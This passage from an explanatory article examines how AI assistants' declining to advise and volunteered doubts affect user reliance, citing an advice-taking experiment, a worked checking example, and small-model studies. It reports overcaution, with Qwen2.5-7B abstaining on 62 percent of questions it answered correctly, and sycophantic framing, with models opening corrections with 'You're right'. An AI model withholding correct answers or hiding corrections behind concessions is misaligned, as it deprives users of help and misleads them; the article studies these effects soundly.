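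In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" for two decisions, and the instructions said it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers had actually picked those two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice on those.

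| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts took significantly more advice from the AI that sometimes declined. Everyone else took less advice from it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Before the first refusal, the two groups of experts accepted advice about equally often when their first choices were wrong. Afterwards, acceptance in those cases was 67 percent with the AI that sometimes declined, but fell to 41 percent with the AI that always advised. Declining seems to have kept experts from losing interest.

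The comparison isn't quite clean, because the AI that always advised used the two extra turns to recommend a different option that was no better than the other good one, and experts may have grown tired of pointless suggestions. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice, but with only 115 experts in the whole study, they could easily have missed a link. They attribute the main effect to lower mental effort, which experts rated at 2.1 out of 5 instead of 2.6, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

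All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not make decisions worse. With an assistant that is sometimes wrong, the same effect could lead experts to accept more mistakes. Experts who occasionally see "no advice available" may assume that the system has vetted everything else, much as caseworkers might assume that a case without an interruption is safe. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the study with some wrong advice among the last decisions.

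### When a volunteered doubt helps

An assistant can also say that it is unsure when it first answers, so the user doesn't have to ask. Like a changed answer, stated doubt is informative only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Suppose ten of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 20 answers, including seven of the wrong ones. A user who spends 4 minutes checking each of those 20 can find seven mistakes in 80 minutes, leaving three among the other 80 answers. If the assistant instead adds a warning to all 100 answers, the warnings take about 17 minutes to read, at 10 seconds each, and don't help the user choose which answers to check.

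Even the selective version casts doubt on 13 right answers. That does little harm if the user checks them, but a user who discards doubtful answers loses 13 right ones to avoid seven wrong ones. Tran's experiment suggests that small models can be much less selective. When allowed to abstain if it wasn't confident, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 94 percent of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62 percent of those it kept getting right. In total, it withheld about 76 wrong answers and 71 right ones.

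An assistant can make a doubt easier to act on by naming the fact that needs checking. "I'm not sure this limit still applies in 2026" does this, whereas "This may contain errors" gives the user nothing to look up. The doubt also has to be easy to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models correcting a user's false claim often mix agreement with the correction, so the user may miss the correction. Another small model in Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B, kept most of its right answers when challenged, but it began 80 percent of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right". Someone who read only the first line of such a reply would have thought the model had changed its answer.
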